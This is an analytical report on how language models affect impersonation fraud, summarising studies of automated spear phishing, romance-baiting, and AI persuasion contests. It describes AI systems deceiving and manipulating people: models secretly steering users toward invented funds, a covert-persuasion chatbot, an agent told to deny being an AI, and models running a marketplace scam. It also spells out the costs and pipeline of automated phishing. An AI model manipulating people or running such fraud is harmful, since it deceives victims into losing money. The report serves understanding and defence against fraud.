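# AI persuasion in personalised, sustained professional communication, and what it means for fraud

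## How fraud by impersonation and trust works

Fraud by impersonation is theft in which a criminal poses as someone the victim trusts, such as a supplier, a chief executive, a bank or a new friend, so that the victim willingly hands over money or information. Criminals did this by letter and telephone long before email, and they still need a believable story and a person able to pay. Language models have made the story easier to write. A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies to whatever a user gives it. Developers can connect a language model to memory and to tools such as a web browser to make an AI agent, which can carry out a task over many steps.

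Phishing is a deceptive message meant to make the recipient click a link, reveal information or send money. Most of the definitions in the *phishing* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary cover only the theft of information, such as bank account numbers. The difference matters later in this report because a criminal who has stolen a password does not yet have any money. Spear phishing is phishing written for one recipient, using facts about that person.

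A pretext is the invented story that makes a fraudulent request look legitimate, such as a notice that the staff benefits website has changed. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from personalisation, which means adding details that tie the story to the target, such as the recipient's name, job title and current project.

### From choosing a target to moving the money

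Most of these frauds follow the same steps. The criminal chooses a target, makes contact, builds a pretext or a relationship, makes the request, and then moves the money out of reach. Investigators divide the process more finely. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation, already ran ATT&CK, a catalogue of how intruders behave in computer systems, but ATT&CK did not cover the end of a fraud. *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) describes a version for fraud that adds two stages, because "success depends on moving and extracting value, not just gaining access". "Positioning" covers what the criminal does after getting in, such as collecting or altering data to prepare the theft. "Monetization" covers turning the proceeds into money the criminal can use.

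MITRE's staff developed the *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) from real incidents, with help from several large banks. The first release covers fraud only from the banks' perspective, and it includes a technique only if the institution can observe its effects. This approach suits fraud that begins with a hacked mailbox better than fraud that begins with two months of friendly chat on a private messaging app, where the bank may see nothing until the first transfer.

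Business email compromise is fraud in which someone poses as an executive, supplier or adviser to divert a company's payment. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims, uses a wider definition in *Business Email Compromise* (2024), which also covers private individuals who make legitimate transfers, such as people buying a house. The FBI's public explainer *Business Email Compromise* (2020) gives typical cases: a regular supplier sends an invoice with a changed address, a chief executive asks an assistant to buy gift cards, or a home buyer receives wiring instructions that seem to come from the title company.

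In each of these cases the criminal exploits an existing relationship. The accounts clerk knows the supplier and expects an invoice, so the criminal only has to change where the payment goes. Sometimes a lookalike email address is enough. More careful criminals first use spear phishing or malware to get into a company's email, read the genuine threads about billing, and send the request when a payment is due. The deception may then take only one message. IC3 found that in 2023 the money often passed through banks in the United Kingdom and Hong Kong, and that more of it was going straight to accounts held for payment processors and cryptocurrency exchanges. Victims have to ask their bank to recall the payment immediately, before the funds are moved again.

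In a romance-baiting scam, the criminal starts with no existing relationship to exploit, builds an emotional bond with the victim over weeks, and then steers them into a fake investment. Many reports call this "pig butchering", a name researchers increasingly avoid because it demeans the victims. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people from inside such operations and five victims, and divide the scam into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker.

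In the Hook, workers send large numbers of casual openers, such as a text supposedly sent to the wrong number. They must quickly learn the person's age, job, family situation and investment experience. Their team then drops people who have little money, answer rarely or keep voicing doubts. The Line is a long period of daily messages, shared confidences and gradual displays of wealth. In the Sinker, senior staff take over and bring the victim onto a fraudulent trading platform, where they show early gains and often allow a small real withdrawal. When the victim later tries to take out more, the staff invent fees and account freezes. At this stage, the victim pays repeatedly and may defend the criminal to worried bank staff or relatives.

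Business email compromise depends on information about a real relationship, and a criminal who has that information needs little conversation. Romance-baiting can start from a random phone number but takes an enormous amount of labour. A tool that produces conversation with little human effort therefore helps romance-baiting more.

### What a language model adds, and what it lacks

Research on the target used to be the slow part of spear phishing. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues describe an AI agent they built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that searched the web for each of their volunteers and wrote a profile, usually after reading two to five sources. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The study's 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*,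 reports that the agent found the right person but little of use in another 8%, and the wrong person in the remaining 4%. The volunteers had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, which made them easier to find than strangers would be.

Automation greatly reduces the cost. When the team did the same work by hand for four targets, it took about 34 minutes per target, including 23 minutes of research. The automated version cost about four cents per email. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, reported a similar cost of about three cents, starting with only an email address and running openly available models on their own machines.

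Fluency in many languages matters most to groups that work across borders. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers use ChatGPT to write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. Bad grammar, once a common warning sign, is now an unreliable one.

Personal details can also backfire. Francia and colleagues asked 180 US workers why particular AI-written phishing emails had or had not convinced them. Of 329 comments about personalisation, 109 were negative, mostly because a detail was wrong or vague. One participant, who does not write lesson plans, received a message about them. Errors in the research step therefore carry through into the pretext, and if a criminal automates the whole process, nobody is there to catch those errors.

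Memory is useful in a long conversation, but the model needs help with it because it works only from the text it is given and does not track the passing of days. Gressel and colleagues built an agent that summarised each day's chat and gave the model these summaries, along with the latest messages, whenever it wrote a reply. A worker in a scam compound may be handling dozens of conversations at once, so software that keeps track of details such as a victim's job interview or a sister's illness is clearly useful.

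A language model can word the request, but it lacks information about how requests normally travel in a given office. Francia and colleagues collected 62 comments about the channel of a message, and 58 were negative. People said that such a message would reach them by telephone or on Microsoft Teams, or that they would look for the document there. Someone reading a company's genuine email threads would know this, as well as the invoice number and the date. A language model can write a spear phishing email to help steal a password, but the criminal cannot use it to read those threads until somebody falls for the email.

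AI persuasion also doesn't provide a way to receive the money. A fraud needs bank accounts that will accept a suspicious transfer, people willing to hold them, and a way to make the funds spendable. Romance-baiting also needs a working fake exchange, but one trafficked worker told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of a trading website costs only a little over $200. Insiders consistently described the final extraction and the laundering as too important to leave to a machine. An AI agent with the right tools might in time take over some of this work, but the fraud would still need the accounts and people to hold them.

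### What the studies measure

Researchers cannot ethically defraud their participants, so they measure something that happens before the loss. These measures vary widely, and headlines often conflate the results.

How convincing people rate a message is the measure furthest removed from an actual loss. Francia and colleagues asked participants to score each email from 0 to 100, and the average rose from 56.6 when GPT-4o was given only the person's workplace to 64.3 when it was also given their name and role, a coworker and a shared project. The share of participants who said they would open the link rose from 31.9% to 43.0%. Participants knew that every message was simulated phishing, and no legitimate emails were mixed in. The researchers warn that such answers cannot estimate real click rates, but the design works well for comparing one level of detail with another.

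The click rate, the share of recipients who open the link in a test message, measures behaviour, so it is stronger evidence than opinion, but it varies with the setting. Heiding and colleagues measured 54% for fully automated emails, the same as for emails by human experts, and 12% for ordinary phishing. In a trial with about 7,700 university email users, Czybik and colleagues measured 10.0% for AI-personalised emails, 24.2% for emails personalised by hand and 3.9% for generic ones. Recruitment probably explains part of the gap between 54% and 10%, because the 101 people in the smaller study had signed up to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails and had supplied some of the facts used in them. Both trials ended at the click, and nobody lost a password or a payment.

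Studies of conversation instead measure trust, using questionnaires about how reliable or emotionally close a partner seemed, and the compliance rate, which is the share of people who do what the partner asks. Gressel and colleagues used both in a week-long experiment with 22 people, in which 46% installed a harmless app at the request of an AI agent and 18% did so at the request of a human partner. Installing the app resembles downloading a trading platform at a scammer's request, but it costs nothing, and the researchers say their figure does not predict financial loss.

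The outcome that matters most is money lost, which appears only in complaints, bank records and court cases. In 2025, for example, victims told the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) that they had lost about $3 billion to business email compromise. That total has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much language models added to the losses.

All four experiments used models that newer ones have since surpassed. Heiding and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gressel and colleagues on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and Czybik and colleagues on open models such as Llama and Mistral. Even *Engineered Persuasion*, published in September 2026, used emails that GPT-4o had written by May 2025. Current models may well write more convincing messages, so the percentages are best read as results for the models tested.

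### Why a click rate is not a fraud rate

Suppose a criminal sends 1,000 spear phishing emails to accounts staff, each with a link to a fake login page. The criminal wants to get into a mailbox and divert a payment. All the numbers below are invented.

| What happens | Number left | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The criminal sends the email | 1,000 | |
| It gets past the spam filter | 900 | 90% |
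| The recipient clicks the link | 90 | 10% |
| The recipient types in a password | 18 | 20% |
| The criminal uses the mailbox to get a payment sent | 4 | 22% |
| Nobody stops or recalls the payment | 2 | 50% |

The click rate in this example is 10%, and the fraud rate is 0.2% of the messages sent. A study that stopped at the third row would measure the click rate but not the fraud rate. For example, a second login step, a suspicious colleague or a bank that responds quickly could change the lower rows without changing the click rate.

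Hardly anyone knows the true values of those lower rows. In their 2024 preprint, Heiding and colleagues wrote the expected revenue from one message as *m* × *p* × *q*, where *m* is the money from a successful fraud, *p* the chance of a click and *q* the chance that a click turns into money. They measured *p* but found a "lack of credible estimates" for *q*, so they used low, middle and high conversion rates from legitimate online marketing (0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9%). At these rates, the 90 clicks above would produce about 0.5, 2 or 7 victims.

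Whether the crime is profitable can depend on the value chosen for *q*. For fully automated emails, the team's estimate ran from a loss of about $11 an hour at the low value to a profit of about $310 an hour at the high one, with the click rate fixed at 54% and the criminal's time valued at average US wages. Those profits are probably too high, as the team notes, because the calculation leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money. It also gives every click the same *q*. A personalised email might bring in people who are already half persuaded, or extra people who are merely curious and leave at the login page, and the click rate would be the same in either case.

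Fraud can be profitable even if few targets fall for it. At the preprint's estimate of five cents per email, including new web domains, the 1,000 messages cost about $50. Two victims at its assumed $136 each would bring in $272, not counting the criminal's time or the cost of moving the money. In business email compromise, a single diverted transfer can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, so one success in many thousands of messages can be enough to make a profit.

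## Contests between AI and expert human persuaders

Click rates measure how people react to a single message. Romance-baiting scams also require keeping a conversation going and persuading the other person. Researchers testing whether language models do this better than people have mostly compared the two on changing political opinions and encouraging charitable donations.

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested language models against the strongest human persuaders they could recruit. Most of the team works at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They published their results in June 2026 and revised them in November. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and they registered their plans for each before collecting data.

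### Laypeople, canvassers and champion debaters

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a partner who argued for the policy, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political, and the persuasive effect is the difference from that group in points on the scale. These are the June figures:

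| Human opponents | Preparation | Humans' effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

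The laypeople came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The team selected them through a three-week elimination tournament, inviting roughly the top tenth of 1,154 competitors. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues and could win up to £1,000.

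The models moved opinion by about 13 points, roughly 1.5 times as much as the debaters did before coaching, and they led on all ten issues. To check for exceptional individuals, the researchers also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The most persuasive, a coached debater, moved opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the models in those experiments. The statistical method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, so it could understate an exceptional person's effect. Without that adjustment, only three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance alone.

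The conversations took place between October 2025 and May 2026. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. These models are newer than those used in most published persuasion trials, but developers have since released stronger ones.

### Why the models won

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with the coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they used 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect on opinion rose by only about 1 point, which could be chance.

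The team also tested the AI with limits on its speed and message length. In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the models to about 51 words and 92 seconds per message, the models tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7. The same models without the limits did 4.2 points better.

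Hackenburg and colleagues think the models win by delivering more information in the time available. They had instructed the models to lead with facts and evidence. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for a slowed one. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Slowing the models also lowered participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned, by nearly 12 points each. Their ratings of how understood they felt fell by about half as much.

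The evidence that speed and length matter is stronger than the evidence that facts do, because the researchers randomly assigned limits on speed and length but only counted factual claims. They also changed speed and length together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The website slightly disadvantaged the humans by blocking copying and pasting and preventing them from typing while they waited for a reply, restrictions that a criminal gang with prepared messages would not face.

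The slowed models are the better guide to fraud, because an AI agent posing as a person would have to write at roughly human speed and length. A supposed friend or manager who answers within a second with 300 words soon looks like a machine, and participants did rate the slowed models as more human. Slowing down would remove the advantage that let the models beat the debaters, but the agent would still argue about as well as a coached champion. That is probably better than most scam workers can manage, and the criminal could run many such conversations at once.

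### Donations of real money

In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked for money instead of agreement. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus from the study. The researchers told the model to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

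In the revised analysis, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, so the AI's effect was more than three times as large. The June version put the figures at 17.2 and 6.4 pence, which is why early news reports said "nearly three times". The ratio is rather uncertain, because in the June analysis the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from zero to about 13 pence. The difference between the AI's effect and the canvassers' is better established. The canvassers also worked by text, without the face-to-face contact that fundraisers often rely on.

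In September 2026 the team followed up with the participants and found that the effects on opinion had shrunk substantially for both human and AI persuaders. People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave. This fading would discourage a political campaign, but it matters less for fraud, where the effect needs to last only until the bank can no longer recall the payment.

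### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these contests, the researchers paid people to discuss one subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 registered voters from three US states used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

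For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It could raise the subject only when it fit naturally into the conversation, and then only once and briefly. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

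Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 percentage points. The true covert effect on support could easily be zero. On a more sensitive three-question index, the covert effect was just detectable, at 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

The models were capable of being more persuasive, as both had moved opinion on basic income by more than half a standard deviation in one conversation in a separate test before the launch. In everyday use they had few opportunities to do so, and raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered it, even though the team added features midway to encourage talk about the economy.

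A shortage of openings cannot be the whole explanation, because participants whose earlier chats had offered more openings received over twice as many of these messages, and their views shifted no further. The messages were also weak. Sentences naming basic income totalled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Even so, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

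This experiment is a better model of a company that secretly slants its chatbot than of a criminal. In a romance-baiting scam, the criminal decides when to mention investments and can return to the subject for days. The participants were also accustomed to a program that planned their trips, which is very different from trusting a supposed partner. But the bottleneck that Velez and colleagues found exists in fraud too. A persuasive AI agent is no use to a scammer until somebody answers the first message, and most people ignore a text that seems meant for someone else.

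### Persuading people of false answers

Political opinions have no correct answers, so a shift in opinion does not show whether anyone was misled. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used quiz questions instead. Other researchers often cite this work as Schoenegger and colleagues, after the first name on an earlier version. In the main experiment, 1,242 people took part as quiz takers or persuaders. Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers. The persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The researchers paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders each time the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

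When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers complied 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. Many of those who complied would have been wrong anyway. Quiz takers working alone got 70.2% of the questions right, compared with 55.1% for those misled by Claude and 62.4% for those misled by a human. Claude therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 points, roughly twice as much as the human persuaders did. In a second experiment, which used DeepSeek v3 and included questions about finance, accuracy fell by 17.5 points.

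Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about 1 point with each later question. The decline came almost entirely from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had seen through one of Claude's false arguments, their compliance on later questions fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Seeing through a human's false argument made no measurable difference. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance. People may have concluded that the AI was unreliable in general.

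A scammer who talks to the same victim for two months has far more chances to be caught than a persuader with ten questions. However, the researchers had warned the quiz takers that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful, a warning most scam victims never get.

### Does personal data help?

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that personal information makes AI more persuasive. In the study, 900 people debated a human or GPT-4 for about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents were told the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant would agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who lacked it. When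 GPT-4 lacked it too, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The same information did not measurably help human debaters.

The important comparison is between GPT-4 with personal data and GPT-4 without it. The original article called that difference statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in an *Author Correction*, traced the claim to a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with a range from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. The experiment was too small to show whether personal data helped a great deal or not at all.

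A much larger study suggests that personalisation has a small benefit. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK. They tried three kinds of personalisation. In the simplest, the model read the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it. In the others, the researchers used this information and nine further personal details to train the model, or to train a second model that picked the most persuasive of several draft replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the effect on opinion, and no method added more than 1 point. Telling a model to concentrate on information raised its effect far more, from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

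The two results are compatible, since the range in the correction easily includes a small effect. Other work is also divided. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts found that GPT-4 messages fitted to up to nine personal attributes were no more effective on average than a good generic message. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites other experiments in which messages matched to people's personality or values did better. The larger study deserves the most weight on changing political opinions, and it suggests that basic personal data adds little to a model that already argues well.

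In these experiments, the model used facts about people to choose an argument. A criminal who knows the supplier's name and the invoice number uses them to make the sender look genuine, and the accounts clerk may need no argument at all. Researching a target could therefore still help a criminal, even though the gain on political questions was only 0.43 points. In the university phishing trial by Czybik and colleagues, AI-personalised emails drew more clicks than generic ones.

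In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 to 9 points by having a second model pick the best draft. That matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This result is more worrying for fraud because a criminal could run a model of that size on a laptop, without an AI company watching. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which would matter less to a scammer than to a political campaign.

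### From opinions and charity to fraud

Fraud requires a victim to act, which demands more of them than changing an opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether success at changing opinions predicts success at getting people to act. They recruited 14,779 UK adults and used models that included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A chat of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a real petition, with their name and email address, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

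In both experiments, there was almost no correlation between how much a combination of model and instructions changed opinions and how many signatures it collected. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best methods for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, at 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a mixture of techniques. With only 15 combinations in one experiment and eight in the other, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, a model's success at changing political opinions is a poor basis for predicting how many people would send it money, and the fact-heavy style that beat the debaters may not work best in a scam.

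Opinions changed mainly among people who had disagreed, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Business email compromise resembles collecting signatures from supporters, because the accounts clerk already intends to pay the supplier.

Two experiments come closer to fraud because the model hid its aim and the choices involved money. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. In the financial studies, participants thought they were testing an investment platform, but Gemini 3 Pro had been secretly told to steer them towards one of two invented funds. Participants who talked to the model were more likely to change their allocation, and to stake a small bonus on it, than people who had read one-sided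 information cards. Telling the model to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency, did not significantly increase the share who staked the bonus. With health supplements, the model changed some beliefs but had no clear effect on spending. Results in India often differed from those in the other two countries. The study had no human advisers for comparison, so it cannot show whether a person would have done as well.

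Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found larger effects with 233 people and imaginary purchases. When the AI had a hidden aim, participants switched to a harmful option in about 60% of financial choices, compared with about a third when it was neutral. Adding established psychological tactics again made little difference. Most participants still called the manipulative agents helpful. However, participants weren't spending their own money, and in both experiments they had reason to trust the AI because the researchers had provided it, whereas a criminal would have to earn people's trust or impersonate someone they already trusted.

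Fraud also deceives the target about who is asking. Save the Children is a real charity, and a donor who checked would have found the request legitimate. An accounts clerk who believes that an email comes from the supplier will often act on two lines of text, so a champion debater's skill adds little. If she doubts it, better arguments cannot prove who the sender is, but a callback check can. A persuasive model might help the criminal most by talking her out of that call, but none of these experiments tested this.

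Being recognised as an AI also matters far more in fraud than in a debate. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, participants correctly identified GPT-4 about three times in four, and those who thought their opponent was an AI tended to agree with it more. An AI impersonating a person would fail once it was recognised. Gressel and colleagues' week-long trust experiment is more relevant to fraud because participants did not know that one partner was an AI, and the researchers had told the model to deny it.

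The contests probably carry over best to romance-baiting, where the criminal has to answer doubts and keep the victim paying. But in their November revision, Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage over strangers might disappear against someone the audience already knows and trusts. A scammer has spent weeks becoming that person by the time he asks for money. Warmth alone also may not persuade people to give money. *Sensed but Not Told* describes charity experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations.

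The small sums are another problem, because giving away part of a £1 bonus takes little thought and people may be much more careful with their savings or their employer's money. A trial of debt-collection calls comes closer to testing this, since the callers asked people to pay money they owed.

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) simulated a fraud through to payment. Ten models played the seller in an online marketplace scam that charges for delivering a supposedly free item, and the same ten models played the buyers, as characters ranging from credulous to guarded. The buyer paid in 61% of 1,200 conversations. The experiment is good evidence that current models will run such a scam when asked, but it does not measure how many people would pay.

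## The phishing trial on 7,700 university email users

Czybik and colleagues published a trial at the USENIX Security conference in 2026 involving 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, who were reading their ordinary work email. People in persuasion experiments usually know they are in a study, so this trial provides better evidence than most about how people respond to AI-written phishing.

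### How the trial worked

The researchers assumed a criminal would start with only a list of work email addresses. Their software first searched the web for each address and saved the text of the top results. Language models then picked out the details about that person and wrote a short profile. Finally, a model chose a suitable sender from a dozen invented ones, such as a conference organiser or a training provider, and wrote an email from that sender containing a link.

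The models were openly available versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Phi, small enough to run on a single graphics card. They often wrote badly structured emails until the team trained one of them on invented examples from GPT-4o, a commercial model.

The search found public information for 4,010 employees, or 52%. From these, Czybik and colleagues picked 100 at random to receive emails personalised by hand and another 600 to receive generic emails as a control group. The remaining 3,310 got an email from the AI system. The search found no public information for the other 3,731 employees, so they all got generic emails.

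A senior researcher with experience of phishing wrote the hand-personalised emails, spending five minutes on each person's web pages and two minutes on the email. The researcher used the same kind of public information and the same invented senders as the AI system. The two generic emails were a password warning adapted from an earlier training exercise and a survey invitation written by GPT-4o. They drew 4.1% and 3.7% of recipients respectively, so it made little difference whether a person or a model had written them.

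The university already ran compulsory phishing exercises for its staff, and the trial became part of one. Data protection officers at both institutions approved the handling of personal data, and the university's administration and elected staff council approved the exercise. Employees did not give consent, and they could not withdraw because that would have required a record of who had clicked. The staff council had insisted on anonymous click counts so that nobody could get into trouble for clicking. The researchers read the personalised emails before sending them, removed four unsuitable ones, and kept all profiles on their own servers until the end of the study. Anyone who clicked reached a page explaining the exercise.

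A week before the first phishing email, staff received a notice that an exercise was coming and that they should delete anything suspicious. The notice probably reduced clicks, since people in an earlier experiment by Baillon and colleagues clicked more without a warning. The university also let the emails past its spam filter, but this probably made little difference, because the filter caught only 1 of 3,949 emails in a separate test.

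### Where the figure of 2.74 comes from

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, to people with public information | 547 | 32 | 5.9% |
| Generic, to people without public information | 3,106 | 112 | 3.6% |

Czybik and colleagues report the AI system's click rate as 10.0% of emails sent. Their other rates, including 3.9% for all generic emails combined, are shares of emails delivered. The table uses delivered emails throughout, which raises the AI figure slightly.

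They also report that personalisation produced 2.74 times as many clicks, based on click rates of 10.8% for all personalised emails and 3.9% for all generic ones. The personalised emails include some written by hand, and without those the ratio falls to 2.6.

Even 2.6 probably overstates the AI system's advantage, because it compares different kinds of people. Most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information, who clicked less often than the others even when the email was the same. Some of them may not have been using their accounts. Only 83% of the emails to this group were delivered, compared with 96% of the AI-personalised ones.

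The 600 randomly chosen controls are a better comparison, since they had public information too. Of those who received a generic email, 5.9% clicked, so AI personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8. This control group had only 32 clicks, and a rough calculation puts the true ratio anywhere between 1.25 and 2.5. Personalisation clearly raised the click rate, but this comparison doesn't support the researchers' statement that it "almost triples" the rate.

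The human writer did more than twice as well as the AI system with similar material. With 99 emails, the human's true rate could be anywhere from 17% to 34%, still well above 10%. But one person wrote all 99, and another expert might have done better or worse. Seven minutes per target was also very little time.

### Why people with long profiles clicked less

The researchers divided the recipients of AI-personalised emails into three groups of similar size by the length of the profile the software had written, and divided the controls the same way.

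| Length of profile | AI-personalised email | Generic email | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% | 2.3 |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% | 1.8 |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% | 1.2 |

People with long profiles clicked on personalised emails only half as often as the rest, although their emails could draw on more information. Greater caution does not seem to explain this, because they clicked on generic emails about as often as everybody else. For this group, personalisation added almost nothing. Each control group had only about 180 people, so the ratios in the last column are approximate.

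Czybik and colleagues think the models handled long profiles badly. Given only two or three facts about somebody, the models used them directly and kept the email short and specific, but given many facts, they paraphrased, generalised and strayed from the subject. In support, the researchers found that 70% of the emails based on long profiles shared few or none of the profile's most common words, compared with 65% for short profiles and 62% for medium ones.

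These differences are small. The researchers also measured how much of each profile's wording reappeared in the email. The typical share was 17% for long profiles and 18% for the others. The explanation is plausible, but these percentages are weak evidence for it, because 17% of a long profile can contain more detail than 18% of a short one.

The subject of the emails may also have affected the results, since most were about conferences, seminars and collaborations. People with long public profiles probably include many established academics, who constantly receive dubious conference invitations. They may have learned to ignore these while remaining as vulnerable as anyone to a password warning. The researchers could not test this explanation because they had no information about participants' jobs or seniority.

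If poor selection of facts was the problem, better models could solve it. In a small test with volunteers, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the local models, although the researchers did not measure whether its emails got more clicks.

### What a click costs

Producing 4,010 personalised emails cost about $120, or three cents per email. Web searches cost $20, and renting a graphics card for about 50 hours cost $100. If one recipient in ten clicks, each click costs 30 cents. The actual cost per click was about 25 cents in the group with short profiles and 50 cents in the group with long ones.

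A criminal deciding whether to personalise emails would look at the additional clicks. The AI system gained about 4.5 more clicks per 100 emails delivered than generic emails to similar people, at a still very low cost of about 66 cents per additional click.

The amount of money the AI saves depends on the cost of the labour it replaces. Heiding and colleagues use hourly wages of $34.55, the US average, and $2.25, their estimate of the global average. At the US wage, seven minutes of human work costs about $4 per email and $17 per click. At the global wage, it costs 26 cents per email and $1.09 per click, less than four times the cost of the AI system. Automation therefore saves the least for groups that already have very cheap or forced labour, although it would still let them contact far more people.

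The 30 cents per click excludes the cost of sending the emails and building the software. Heiding and colleagues estimate that the web domains needed to avoid spam filters add about one cent per message, which would raise the cost of a click to 40 cents. They estimate that building the software takes 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. They calculate that, at the global wage, a criminal would have to target 2,832 people to recover that cost if 7.9% of clicks lead to money, 9,878 if 2.35% do, and 45,860 if 0.6% do.

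Those numbers assume that 54% of recipients click, as in the team's own trial. With the 10% click rate from Braunschweig, the same formula gives about 16,000 people for the highest conversion rate and 69,000 for the middle one. At the lowest rate, the emails never pay for themselves. Like the team's other estimates, these assume $136 per successful fraud, so they describe mass fraud against individuals better than diverted company payments.

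### Why a smaller trial found 54%

In the trial by Heiding and colleagues, AI-written emails and emails by human experts both had a click rate of 54%, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The two trials' results differ on how often people click and on whether AI can match a skilled human.

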